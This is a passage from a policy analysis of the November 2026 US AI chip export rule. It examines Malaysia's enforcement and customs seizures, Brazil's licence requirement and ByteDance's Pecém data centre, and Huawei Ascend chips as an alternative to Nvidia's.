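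The agreement is not in force. Under Article 7.2, it takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Malaysia signed the agreement but never ratified it, after a strong reaction at home against terms that critics considered lopsided. In December 2025, soon after becoming trade minister, Johari signalled that he wanted to renegotiate.

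In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind the 19% rate. On 16 March Johari said the agreement was "not on hold" and "no longer there", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The next day he appeared to retreat, saying that Malaysia had not heard from Washington about a cancellation. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) notes that neither side had sent the written notice required to terminate it. In June, The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) still described the agreement as unratified.

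Tham argues that the court's decision may have left the security clauses intact, because they never rested on the emergency tariff law. She calls them the core of what the United States secured from Malaysia. Her argument would matter if the two governments revived the agreement with a new basis for the tariffs. For now, the agreement is unratified, so the clauses do not oblige Malaysia to align, regardless of the ruling.

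Malaysia still wants the benefits of the agreement. The United States has proposed additional tariffs on it for alleged excess manufacturing capacity, and in November 2026 Johari responded by invoking the agreement's 19% rate. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports his view that Malaysia should keep the advantage of being among the first to sign. Xinhua's *Malaysia rejects U.S. excess-capacity claims* (2026) adds that MITI denied having excess capacity that distorts world markets and promised an update by the first quarter of 2027. Relying on the tariff rate is awkward because Malaysia has called the agreement null and void, and American negotiators can respond by asking about the export-control clause in the same agreement.

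### The two seizures

Malaysian customs began finding misdeclared AI servers about a year after the permit duty took effect. On 5 June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 server units containing advanced AI chips in the free trade zone, where goods can change planes without formally entering the country. The servers had been declared as "computer components". The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, values them at RM52.9 million (roughly US$13 million). On 15 October, officers found 30 more, declared as electric components and worth about RM50 million (US$12.2 million).

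Both shipments came in by air and were to go on to another Asian country without a permit. Customs believes one syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts, according to *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. In each case, officers called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment to help with the investigation.

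Citing continuing investigations, officials did not name the country the servers came from, the country they were going to, the Malaysian companies involved, or the chip model. China is the obvious guess for the destination, but customs has not confirmed it.

The June servers were worth about $180,000 each and the October ones about $400,000, so the second shipment probably held newer or more powerful machines. If each server had the usual eight chips, customs stopped about 800 chips, or 0.6% of the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded a single order with more than 20 times as many H200 servers as the 102 servers that customs stopped.

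The seizures show that the permit law can work, because customs could hold the servers without first proving that anyone had deceived Nvidia or Dell. They also support the American complaint about transshipment, as a syndicate evidently considered Malaysia a good transit point. They provide no evidence about the data centres in Johor, since neither shipment is known to have come from one and airport customs officers cannot see chips that a Chinese company uses remotely.

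### The inquiries of November

When the Megaspeed scandal broke in the second week of November, the government first played it down. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry announced the customs check on re-exported chips and added that earlier visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant had been routine and did not mean anyone had been cleared. Anwar said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia.

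On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that local authorities would review whether companies had re-exported chips and whether they had followed Malaysian law. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) links to an earlier Malaysiakini report that police had been investigating alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025. If that is right, either the trade ministry did not know about the police investigation or Johari's statement of 10 November was narrower than it sounded.

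Malaysia had already investigated a related case in 2025, after reports that a Chinese company was using servers with Nvidia chips in the country to develop AI. It found no evidence of illicit trade, which is unsurprising because renting a server that stays in place involves no trade in chips. The New York Times has reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. Chips used there for Alibaba were not in China, so the report weakens the smuggling allegation for those machines, but it also confirms the rental business that Washington wanted to stop.

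BIS then put Megaspeed and six other firms on the Entity List, with three of them under Malaysia. MITI replied that only two of these, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, were Malaysian. It said that PT Megaspeed International, which Tan identifies as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, was neither an operator nor a tenant of any data centre in Malaysia.

Malaysia's investment authority nonetheless told data centres about all seven firms and advised against hosting them, leasing them space or providing them with services. This arguably goes beyond what American law requires. The Entity List controls sales of goods under American jurisdiction and does not itself forbid a Malaysian landlord from renting floor space to a listed firm. In practice Malaysia was doing what Article 5.2(2) of the unratified agreement would have required.

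### Lenders and operators after the rule

Banks reacted before the rule existed. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new data centres in Malaysia had stalled by 13 November, and that they expected delays of up to six months until Washington made its position clear. One investment banker said that once the United States opens a probe into a company, "no lender will touch you". YTL Power, which holds YTL's data-centre business, lost about RM5.5 billion that week, an eighth of its market value. When BIS announced the rule, data-centre shares fell sharply again. Shares in MN Holdings, an engineering contractor, fell as much as 19% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

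These were early reactions to an uncertain situation, and one day's share prices are poor evidence of lasting harm. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. He expected trouble for projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply. The former project manager was more pessimistic and thought that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-east Asia might not materialise.

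How much the rule affects companies depends on what their Chinese customers use the computing for. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a cluster at the rule's threshold of about 760 chips draws roughly one megawatt. About 700 megawatts of Malaysian capacity serves the Chinese market. Nearly every dedicated AI cluster within it must exceed the threshold, including the 36,000-chip cluster that ByteDance arranged to use. The rule does not affect ordinary cloud services and recommender systems, and industry sources told Mustaffa that data centres with broader businesses may avoid the most severe effects.

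The licence requirement applies to Malaysian-owned operators even if they turn away every Chinese customer. Before the rule came out, a banker told Teoh that demand still exceeded supply, but "if the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute".

The day before the rule took effect, Johari told operators to comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the treatment of services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that he would notify all 117 approved projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements. Operators with Chinese customers above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence, so waiting for an explanation left them less time to get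 one.

On 6 December Anwar assigned Johari and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah, to assess the effects of US chip restrictions on Malaysia's semiconductor industry, according to CNA's *Malaysia PM Anwar chooses ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). That industry is much older than the data centres and sold RM56.2 billion of chips to the United States in 2024. Anwar called the matter quite worrying but under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

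### The request for a list of importers

On 1 December Johari asked the United States to give Malaysia the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He told parliament that his officials could not enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", as quoted in The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The Star's *US must list Nvidia chip importers in M'sia* (2026) reports that he wanted data-centre operators on the list too.

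The request is reasonable because Washington wants Malaysian officials to stop chips from leaving, and they cannot notice that servers are missing from a site if nobody told them the servers had arrived. BIS is in a good position to help, since it should soon learn from the new licence applications and monthly reports who lawfully imports new chips. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but it lets the Commerce Secretary release information in the national interest.

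The list would be much less useful for chips that arrived earlier, when Malaysian companies needed no licence, because BIS has no applications for them. Nvidia's own records would not supply the missing information, because Nvidia's chips often reach the final buyer through a server maker, as they did through Aivres in the Megaspeed case.

Malaysia could have tracked incoming chips itself, since it approves every data-centre project and its customs service handles the imports. Yet for sixteen months it required a permit for chips leaving the country while keeping no proper record of those coming in. Johari said on 12 November that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Such a law would make Malaysia less dependent on what Washington chooses to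 share.

### Whether cooperation paid

Malaysia's cooperation has not improved its access to chips. Its companies did not need an American licence when it introduced the permit duty, but they do now. Indian companies do not need one, although India promised less and has made no seizures that Washington has publicly praised.

The best defence of Malaysia's approach is that it delayed American restrictions. The Commerce Department did not issue the rule it was reportedly drafting in July 2025, and Malaysia's permit requirement may be one reason. If so, the industry gained sixteen more months to import chips and sign customers. But the department also issued no replacement for the Diffusion Rule for the rest of the world during those months, and the Trump administration was in trade talks with China, so the department could easily have held back even without Malaysia's permit requirement.

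Malaysia was listed mainly, I would guess, because of where its Chinese customers were.

BIS justified the list by the risk of diversion, and the seizures and American indictments that mention Malaysia gave it some grounds. But half of the country's working capacity served the Chinese market, operators did not have to disclose their users, and no Malaysian law covered remote access. Better policing at the airport could not have changed these conditions. Politics probably added to the suspicion. In May 2025 a deputy minister had announced a project using Huawei's chips, though the government disowned the project almost at once. In March 2026 Johari had declared the trade agreement void.

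Malaysia could not easily have stayed off the list, since neither police inquiries nor membership of Pax Silica kept Singapore off it. But it could have strengthened its position to ask for licences afterwards. In July 2025 it could have required importers to register their chips, and data centres to report their large customers, as a condition of approval or of a power connection. The trade agreement would not have prevented this, since Article 2.1 forbids import licensing that restricts American goods, which a simple register would not do.

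If Malaysia had required registration, some Chinese customers would have moved to Indonesia or Thailand rather than have a Malaysian ministry record their names, and Johor would have lost business that was legal at the time. The government might have accepted that loss if it expected Washington to act eventually, but if the collapse of the Diffusion Rule made it doubt that, it had good reason to keep the customers.

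Malaysia also got little in return for its promise on export controls. It could have asked for something definite, such as licence-free supply for operators that passed an agreed inspection. Washington granted the UAE a version of that nine months later, though the UAE had offered far more money and help in a war. Malaysia had less to offer, but it hosted one of the largest AI data centres outside the United States and was already enforcing controls on American chips. The UAE rule shows that Washington is sometimes willing to reward such enforcement.

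Anwar said on 1 December that his government would not accept conditions that prevent China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. The November rule contains no such conditions, so he was presumably refusing in advance a demand he expected from American negotiators. They will soon have an opportunity to make it, because operators with large Chinese customers need their licences by 17 February 2027 and Malaysia expects news on the proposed American tariffs by the end of March. Washington can offer relief on one in return for concessions on the other.

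## Brazil: a licence duty and a data centre for TikTok's owner

Malaysia had policed the movement of American chips for sixteen months before BIS listed it, while Brazil had not and had little apparent reason to. The best-known smuggling cases ran through Southeast Asia. When Ryan Fedasiuk attributed the November 2026 list to transshipment, he named only the four Asian countries.

BIS nonetheless gave the same reason for all five, a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Queiroz (2026) points out in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the rule names no Brazilian company and offers no evidence of diversion in Brazil, and concludes that the listing is preventive.

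Brazilian companies now need licences for advanced chips, but American-owned competitors in Brazil do not. Aragon (2026) complains in *Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips* that two data centres in the same Brazilian city can therefore face different conditions for the same equipment.

### The data centre at Pecém

Omnia, a Brazilian data-centre developer and operator, is building a 300-megawatt complex for ByteDance at the port of Pecém in Ceará, a state on Brazil's northeastern coast. It will be ByteDance's largest outside China, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Ximenes (2026) in *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa após restrição*. Casa dos Ventos, a Brazilian wind-power developer, is the energy partner. EconoTimes' *ByteDance’s $40 Billion Brazil Project Signals Latin America’s Data-Center Appeal* puts the whole planned complex at $40 billion and credits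 energy, land and government incentives with drawing developers to the region.

Three hundred megawatts could run about 210,000 H100s with their servers and cooling, some 280 times the number at which the November rule requires a licence for serving Chinese customers. ByteDance will probably install far fewer, because a video app also needs a lot of storage and ordinary servers. The company has said that the site will support TikTok only in markets outside the United States, Europe, China and Brazil, and that it is not for AI training. That does not rule out running models that ByteDance has trained elsewhere, which BIS also wants to restrict. Recommending videos is exempt, but generating them with a large model would probably not be.

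Ten days before BIS released the rule, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was looking for developers for a second phase of the project, larger than the first. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) also reports that ByteDance had held preliminary talks about a separate site to serve Brazilian customers. The site at the port can qualify for tax incentives by serving customers abroad, which helps explain why ByteDance would serve Brazilian customers from elsewhere.

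The rule has already delayed the project's financing. Omnia wants to borrow $1.2 billion, and around September a group of banks including BNP Paribas, Citigroup, Santander and two Chinese state banks began offering parts of the loan to other lenders. They had expected to finish in November. Ximenes reports that some banks that had approved the credit have suspended it while they reassess the regulatory risk. A site of this size full of the best AI chips would cost about $11 billion at Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, so the loan probably pays mostly for buildings and power equipment. Access to chips still matters to the lenders because ByteDance has less use for a data centre it cannot equip.

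Construction of the data centre continues while the banks deliberate (InfoMoney, *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda*, 2026). A Brazilian court could still stop it, whatever the US government does. In September, federal prosecutors and public defenders sued to block the project (Diário do Nordeste, *MPF e DPU protocolam na Justiça ação contra data center do TikTok*, 2026). The same week, Fischer's *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok* (2026) reported that four civil society groups, including the consumer organisation Idec, had asked for an immediate halt to construction.

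Bloomberg also describes an exemption that might help ByteDance, for cheaper technology of the kind that social media companies normally use. But *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* (Costa, 2026) states in its title that the exemption does not guarantee chips for the data centre. Omnia is Brazilian and ByteDance is Chinese, so neither qualifies for the exemption for American buyers. If ByteDance buys advanced chips itself, it also needs the older licence for Chinese companies' foreign branches. Its safest course would be to use processors too weak to fall under the controls, which may be enough for ranking and delivering videos.

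### Why Brazil is on the list

The rule gives no reason for listing Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) calls the Pecém project the most likely explanation. This fits the circumstances, since Brazil is the only listed country outside Southeast Asia and is about to host a very large data centre for ByteDance, a Chinese company that already rents American chips in Malaysia. Souza's *Data center no Brasil* argues that the rule targets the computing Brazil wants to sell abroad, and uses ByteDance as its example.

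BIS did not need to list Brazil to control Pecém, because the remote-access requirement applies worldwide. Listing Brazil adds a licence requirement for Brazilian banks, universities and cloud companies that have no Chinese customers. The exemption for recommender systems may explain why BIS listed Brazil anyway. If most of TikTok's work does not count towards the threshold, a licence requirement based on the destination gives BIS a chance to examine chips that it might otherwise not see. Officials may also have expected Chinese demand to move elsewhere once Malaysia became harder to use, and Bloomberg's report of a second phase at Pecém would have given them a reason to look at Brazil.

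Igor Lucena, an economist at the research institute FGV IBRE, told Galão (2026), in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump*, that the listing reflects long-standing American displeasure with Brazil's regulation of big technology companies and with its government's criticism of Washington. This would explain why BIS chose Brazil over other countries with cheap power and Chinese investors, but not why Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, received identical treatment. The White House and the Treasury drafted the rule, which gives Lucena's view a little support because they have more interest than BIS in general quarrels with foreign governments.

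Chinese cloud companies are another possible concern. C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições* (2026) links to a report that Chinese AI is advancing in Brazil with government contracts and 40% lower cloud prices. But Chinese companies already needed a licence to bring advanced chips into Brazil, so this trend alone gave BIS little reason to impose a new requirement on Brazilian companies.

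The Pecém data centre is the most probable cause of the licence duty, since no other known project in Brazil comes so close to what the rule is meant to stop. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the project would also have been an excellent justification for officials who wanted leverage over Brazil for other reasons.

### Redata and the federal supercomputer

Redata is a tax regime that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva launched in September 2025 to attract data centres. In its original form it suspended federal taxes on servers and other equipment. In return, companies had to use clean energy, reserve at least a tenth of their capacity for the Brazilian market and invest 2% of the value of their equipment in Brazilian research. The regime did not change ICMS, a state tax on goods. In June 2026 the industry association Brasscom expected Brazil's processing capacity to triple but called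 ICMS the main obstacle to investment, according to *ICMS trava corrida do Brasil por data centers, diz Brasscom* (Camargo, 2026).

Brazilian legislators can offer tax relief through Redata, but they have no power over the American licence requirement, which also changes who gains most from the scheme. A Brazilian operator and an American one may claim the same relief, but only the Brazilian one has to wait for a BIS licence. Queiroz may be right that the requirement does not make Brazilian projects unviable, but Brazil could still give up tax revenue to help American-owned data centres that already have an advantage over its own companies.

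Redata was also meant to make Brazil an exporter of computing, since most of a site's capacity could serve foreign customers. Operators that sell computing abroad using American chips now have to check who is behind each customer. Large American cloud companies already have staff for these checks, while a new Brazilian operator would have to hire some.

The federal government has a more direct problem with its own supercomputer. The science ministry plans to spend about R$1 billion, roughly $200 million, on computing for AI through the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC). Queiroz expects the performance requirements to call for thousands of AI processors, which is plausible. At the price Megaspeed recorded, $3.2 million for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, the whole budget would buy about 60 racks, or some 4,500 chips. The ministry would get fewer after paying for storage, cooling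 and electricity.

The rule does not mention the project, and whether the ministry needs a licence depends on which processors it chooses. It will probably need one for Nvidia's or AMD's best, because the licence requirement for Brazil has no exception for public bodies. The UAE's government agencies can buy the same chips without a licence. Brazil is arguably worse off than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule, when BIS would normally have approved orders up to a country limit. Sixty racks come to about 170 million TPP, well within that limit.

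The ministry could avoid the licence by letting an American company own the machine and rent it to LNCC. That would give Brazilian researchers the computing power, probably sooner, but it would defeat much of the purpose, which is to depend less on foreign infrastructure.

### Tariffs, platforms and minerals

Brazil was already in a wider dispute with Washington. In July 2025 Trump ordered tariffs of 50% on many Brazilian goods. He cited Brazil's prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, and Brazilian court orders against American social media platforms. That month his trade representative also opened an investigation into Brazilian practices, including digital trade, ethanol and deforestation. The US Supreme Court's ruling against the emergency tariffs did not affect the investigation.

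The dispute flared up again in November 2026 after three weeks of relative calm, according to *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026). The chip restrictions came alongside American pressure on Brazil's farm exports, and *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil* (Galão, 2026) treats the two as part of the same confrontation. The Brazilian Report noted that the lower house of Congress was about to vote on a bill about big technology companies, the issue that Lucena thinks put Brazil on the list.

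Washington has not publicly offered chips in return for concessions on any of this. Aragon says BIS can judge applications on grounds including national security, foreign policy and the host country's cooperation with American export enforcement. Cooperation on enforcement is thus the only demand on Brazil's government that BIS has openly attached to chips, and it applies to the other listed countries too. But "foreign policy" is a broad ground. An official could delay the application for LNCC's supercomputer while negotiators discussed the platform bill or access to minerals, and outsiders would see the delay but not the reason for it.

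### The response in Brazil

Lula's government reacted cautiously. The day after the announcement, it was still assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Caution makes some sense because BIS is still accepting comments on the rule, and a public quarrel might make it harder to win an exemption for universities or government agencies.

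Reactions outside government were sharper. Lucena said the restriction could be one of the harshest sanctions the United States had ever imposed on Brazil, and that it would confine the country to AI of low and medium complexity. That seems too strong, because the rule requires a licence and is not a ban, and Brazilian developers can still rent the newest chips from American cloud companies, including those with data centres in Brazil. The 2025 tariffs also hit far more Brazilian businesses. Companies that want to own the chips are the most exposed, and Lucena may prove right about them if licences take as long as G42's did.

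The AI specialists consulted by Bloomberg expected Chinese technology companies to find investing in Brazilian data centres more complicated but not impossible, because Nvidia and other exporters can still apply for licences.

Aragon blames Brazilian governments as well as the American one. The science ministry reported in December 2025 that Brazil imported more than 85% of the chips it used. Ceitec, the state-owned chip company, might have developed more skills in Brazil, but the Bolsonaro government authorised its closure in 2020 and 110 employees left the following year. Lula reversed the decision in 2023. Aragon is right that dismantling an engineering team is quicker than rebuilding one. But Ceitec was far from being able to make AI processors, so keeping it open would not have exempted Brazil from the licence requirement.

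### What Brazil can offer or withhold

Nearly nine tenths of Brazil's electricity comes from renewable sources, which appeals to technology companies that are short of power and have promised to cut emissions. But American companies can already equip Brazilian data centres without a licence, so Washington does not have to concede anything for them to use this power. To gain leverage, Brazil would have to make these companies' access to that power less certain, for example by reserving Redata's benefits for operators from countries that let Brazilian companies buy chips on equal terms. A 2025 law already lets the government retaliate against foreign trade measures. But Brazil would risk losing investment that it created Redata to attract, because companies can build data centres elsewhere.

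Minerals may be worth more to Washington. Brazil has the world's second-largest known reserves of rare earths, and Pax Silica exists partly to find suppliers outside China. Brazil mines very little of its rare earths so far, so it could not hurt American manufacturers by withholding them. It can offer a share in future mines, with permits and long contracts. Brazil also dominates the supply of niobium, which strengthens steel, but cutting off exports would hurt its own producers, as well as customers who have nothing to do with chips.

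Brazil's third asset is a market of more than 210 million people in which American platforms and cloud companies earn a great deal. Washington wants changes to the bill on big technology companies, so Brazil's Congress could use the bill to bargain. That would mean trading domestic regulation for processors, and BIS could withdraw a licence exemption more easily than Brazil's Congress could pass a law again.

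A narrower offer would require Brazil to give up less. If Pecém caused the listing, the government could require Omnia to register the site's advanced chips and report what they are used for. It could then share that information with BIS. Unlike Malaysia, Brazil could do this before the chips arrive. ByteDance would have to accept that American officials might see the records of its largest data centre outside China, and it might prefer to install weaker chips.

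## Huawei and the other alternatives to American chips

Brazil's science ministry could try to avoid the American licence requirement by building its supercomputer with Chinese processors. The better the alternative, the less Washington can ask for in return for a licence. AMD's and Google's chips fall under the same controls as Nvidia's, so the next best option is Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Ascend chips beside Nvidia's

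Huawei's older Ascend 910B performs about 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against about 1,000 trillion for Nvidia's H100, according to a table in Hamamoto's *Why “Using” Huawei Ascend 910B Can Violate U.S. Export Rules* (2026). Hamamoto rates the 910B at 60–70% of an H100, but the figures in his table give 32%. His percentage better fits Huawei's next chip, the 910C, which joins two such processors in one package and would reach about 64%. In *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, Hart (2026) estimates that the 910C runs language models at 60–70% of the H100's speed. Hart puts it at about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's newer B300 on 4-bit numbers, a format that makes models cheaper to run.

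Ascend chips also provide less computing power for the money. In Hamamoto's table, a 910B costs a little over half as much as an H100, but at least one and a half times as much per unit of computing power.

Huawei launched the first chip of its newer 950 family in China in March 2026, and Alibaba and ByteDance have bought it (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei's September 2025 roadmap listed the 950 at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half the H100's rate. By that measure it is no faster than the 910C, but it has faster links between chips and supports the low-precision formats that newer models use.

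Huawei's Ascend 960 is due in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, and each should have double the computing power of the generation before it, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The 960 would roughly match the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The 970 would equal about two H100s, still less than a B200. If Huawei keeps to this schedule, its individual chips will go from about five years behind Nvidia's to three or four.

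Huawei argues that linking up to 100,000 chips can make up for the weakness of each one. This works to some extent, but it takes more chips and electricity to get the same result, which a Gulf state with cheap power might accept. Huawei's software also makes it harder to train models. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia's chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models. Most governments mainly want to run models, so Huawei's Ascend chips suit them better than they suit a company like G42.

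### Output, and what is left for export

Huawei aims to ship about 750,000 of its new chips for running models in 2026, according to the trade publication Capacity. Each has half the computing power of an H100, so together they would match 375,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped more than five times that much computing power in Google's chips in a single quarter of 2026.

The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei far exceeded most analysts' expectations, making two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, their combined computing power would be about 4% of Nvidia's output in the first year and 2% in the second. The percentage would fall because Nvidia's output would grow faster, even though Huawei would be making more and better chips.

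High-bandwidth memory is likelier than factory space to limit production of Huawei's Ascend processors. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the processors, would be able to produce 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that a third of that would be enough for millions of processors. But American controls have cut Chinese firms off from the newest memory products of all three leading makers. Huawei designed its own memory for the Ascend 950 but has disclosed little about how much of it anyone can make.

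Nobody has published a figure for what remains after Chinese demand, but it appears to be very little. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, about a fifth of the 750,000 target. Huawei recently raised that chip's price by 60%, citing tight component supplies. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market to reach 646 billion yuan, more than $90 billion, by 2030. The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* gives that figure as the company's expected sales for 2026. Huawei therefore has room to grow at home for years, and its reasons for exporting now are mostly political. It leads a Beijing-backed campaign to spread Chinese technology abroad.

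If it nevertheless set aside a tenth of the 750,000 chips for foreign buyers, they would get about 37,500 H100-equivalents, less than the Diffusion Rule's default limit for one country over three years.

### The American warning against using Ascend chips

Buyers of Ascend chips also run a legal risk. BIS described it in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on 13 May, the day the agency announced it would stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule. General Prohibition 10, an older rule, forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item if they know that someone broke US export law in connection with it.

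BIS reasons that Chinese designers of advanced chips probably used American software, and their factories probably used tools derived from American technology, so the foreign direct product rules bring the chips under American export law. Sending the design to the factory and sending the finished chip back would then both have needed US licences. If nobody obtained them, the chip is probably the product of a violation.

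The prohibition applies only to people who know about the violation, but awareness of a high probability of one counts as knowledge. BIS gave the whole industry that awareness by publishing its reasoning and naming the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It had done something similar in 2022, when it listed aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent breach of its rules, which made servicing them anywhere risky. Lichtenbaum (2025), a former Commerce Department official who once ran its export administration, describes this precedent in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*.

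Lichtenbaum adds that BIS officials have interpreted the guidance very broadly when talking to companies. Under this reading, supplying a part that someone else will build into an Ascend server or updating software that supports the chip could count as a breach. He says the legal basis for this is unclear, because the supplier of a cable or a program arguably does nothing to the chip itself.

The Commerce Department first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American rules. China accused Washington of undermining trade talks the two had just held in Geneva, and the department softened its statement to warn of risks instead (The Japan Times). China's commerce ministry replied that only the wording had changed, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The ministry was right, since the guidance still threatens companies in the United States "and abroad" with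 fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. Beijing also threatened legal consequences for anyone who helped carry out the American measures (Fortune (2025)), so a company with business in both countries could face penalties whichever country's instructions it followed.

Hamamoto writes that BIS had not withdrawn the guidance by October 2026. The guidance rests largely on the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which the November 2026 rule kept, as Morrison Foerster notes. The guidance probably covers the 950 family too, because BIS described its list of chips as incomplete. The family's 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second also give a TPP of about 8,000, well above the main threshold of 4,800.

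BIS could not realistically imprison a Malaysian minister for approving an Ascend data centre, but it could deny American goods to the company running the centre. That would matter a great deal to a telecoms operator but very little to a firm that has already lost access to those goods.

### Offers abroad since 2025

Malaysia was the first country to test this warning, whether or not it meant to. On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS published it, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching launched an AI system run by a local firm, Skyvast, on servers with eight Ascend chips each. Skyvast and the Chinese chip-testing firm Leadyo planned to install 3,000 chips by 2026 (TrendForce (2025)). Within days the government was playing down its involvement. If the chips were 910Cs, all 3,000 would have been equivalent to about 1,900 H100s, a small gain for a country that could then buy Nvidia's best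 chips without an American licence.

Huawei also approached buyers in the Gulf in 2025. American officials disagreed about how to respond, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Some wanted to approve Gulf chip sales quickly, before Huawei could win customers and later sell them larger volumes. Others argued that Nvidia's dominance gave Washington time to insist on stronger security conditions. Humain ruled out buying from Huawei. By August 2026, after more than a year of attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, Huawei had no confirmed exports of Ascend chips for AI data centres, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026).

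That month Huawei bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government within twelve months. It offered 2,008 chips, of which 1,408 were 950DTs for training models. Pixel Magazine estimates that the whole package is equivalent to a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips, which is consistent with Huawei's specifications. The US State Department nonetheless began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft (Stan 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September and agreed with President Sissi to expand cooperation on AI. The data-centre deal went to the Americans, according to the title of Lee (2026), *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, published by the US-funded broadcaster Alhurra.

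Huawei's bid may have helped Egypt more as a bargaining tool than the chips themselves would have. The offer equaled 0.3% of Huawei's production target, yet it brought three of the largest American technology companies into negotiations.

| Date | Place | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, through Skyvast | The government distanced itself within days |
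| 2025–2026 | Gulf and Southeast Asia | Approaches to several buyers | No confirmed export by August 2026 |
| June 2026 | Latin America | Ascend chips in Huawei's own cloud | Under study, with no date |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips | Reportedly lost to an American offer |
| September 2026 | Malaysia | 910C chips for a national AI project | Nothing signed when Bloomberg reported it |
| November 2026 | Customers outside China | Rented Ascend 950 clusters | On sale since 30 November |

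Malaysia returned to the idea in September 2026. The government was leaning towards the 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under its control, according to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project (Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*). No foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. A source cited by Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, said officials regarded the choice as purely commercial.

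The commercial case for buying from Huawei is odd, given what a 910C can do. Data centres have brought Malaysia nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to CNA, and much of that depends on American chips. The purchase would put that industry at risk for a project worth half a per cent as much. It makes more sense if officials wanted a system that Washington could not cut off, or wanted Washington to think they might buy one.

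Huawei's newest offer, available since 30 November 2026, lets customers outside China rent Ascend 950 clusters through its cloud, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. BIS will find this harder to police than an order for 2,008 processors, because there is no shipment for American diplomats to hear about. Renting may still count as "use" under the May 2025 guidance, but BIS would have to prove that the customer knew which chips the service ran on.

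### Do strict controls push buyers to Huawei?

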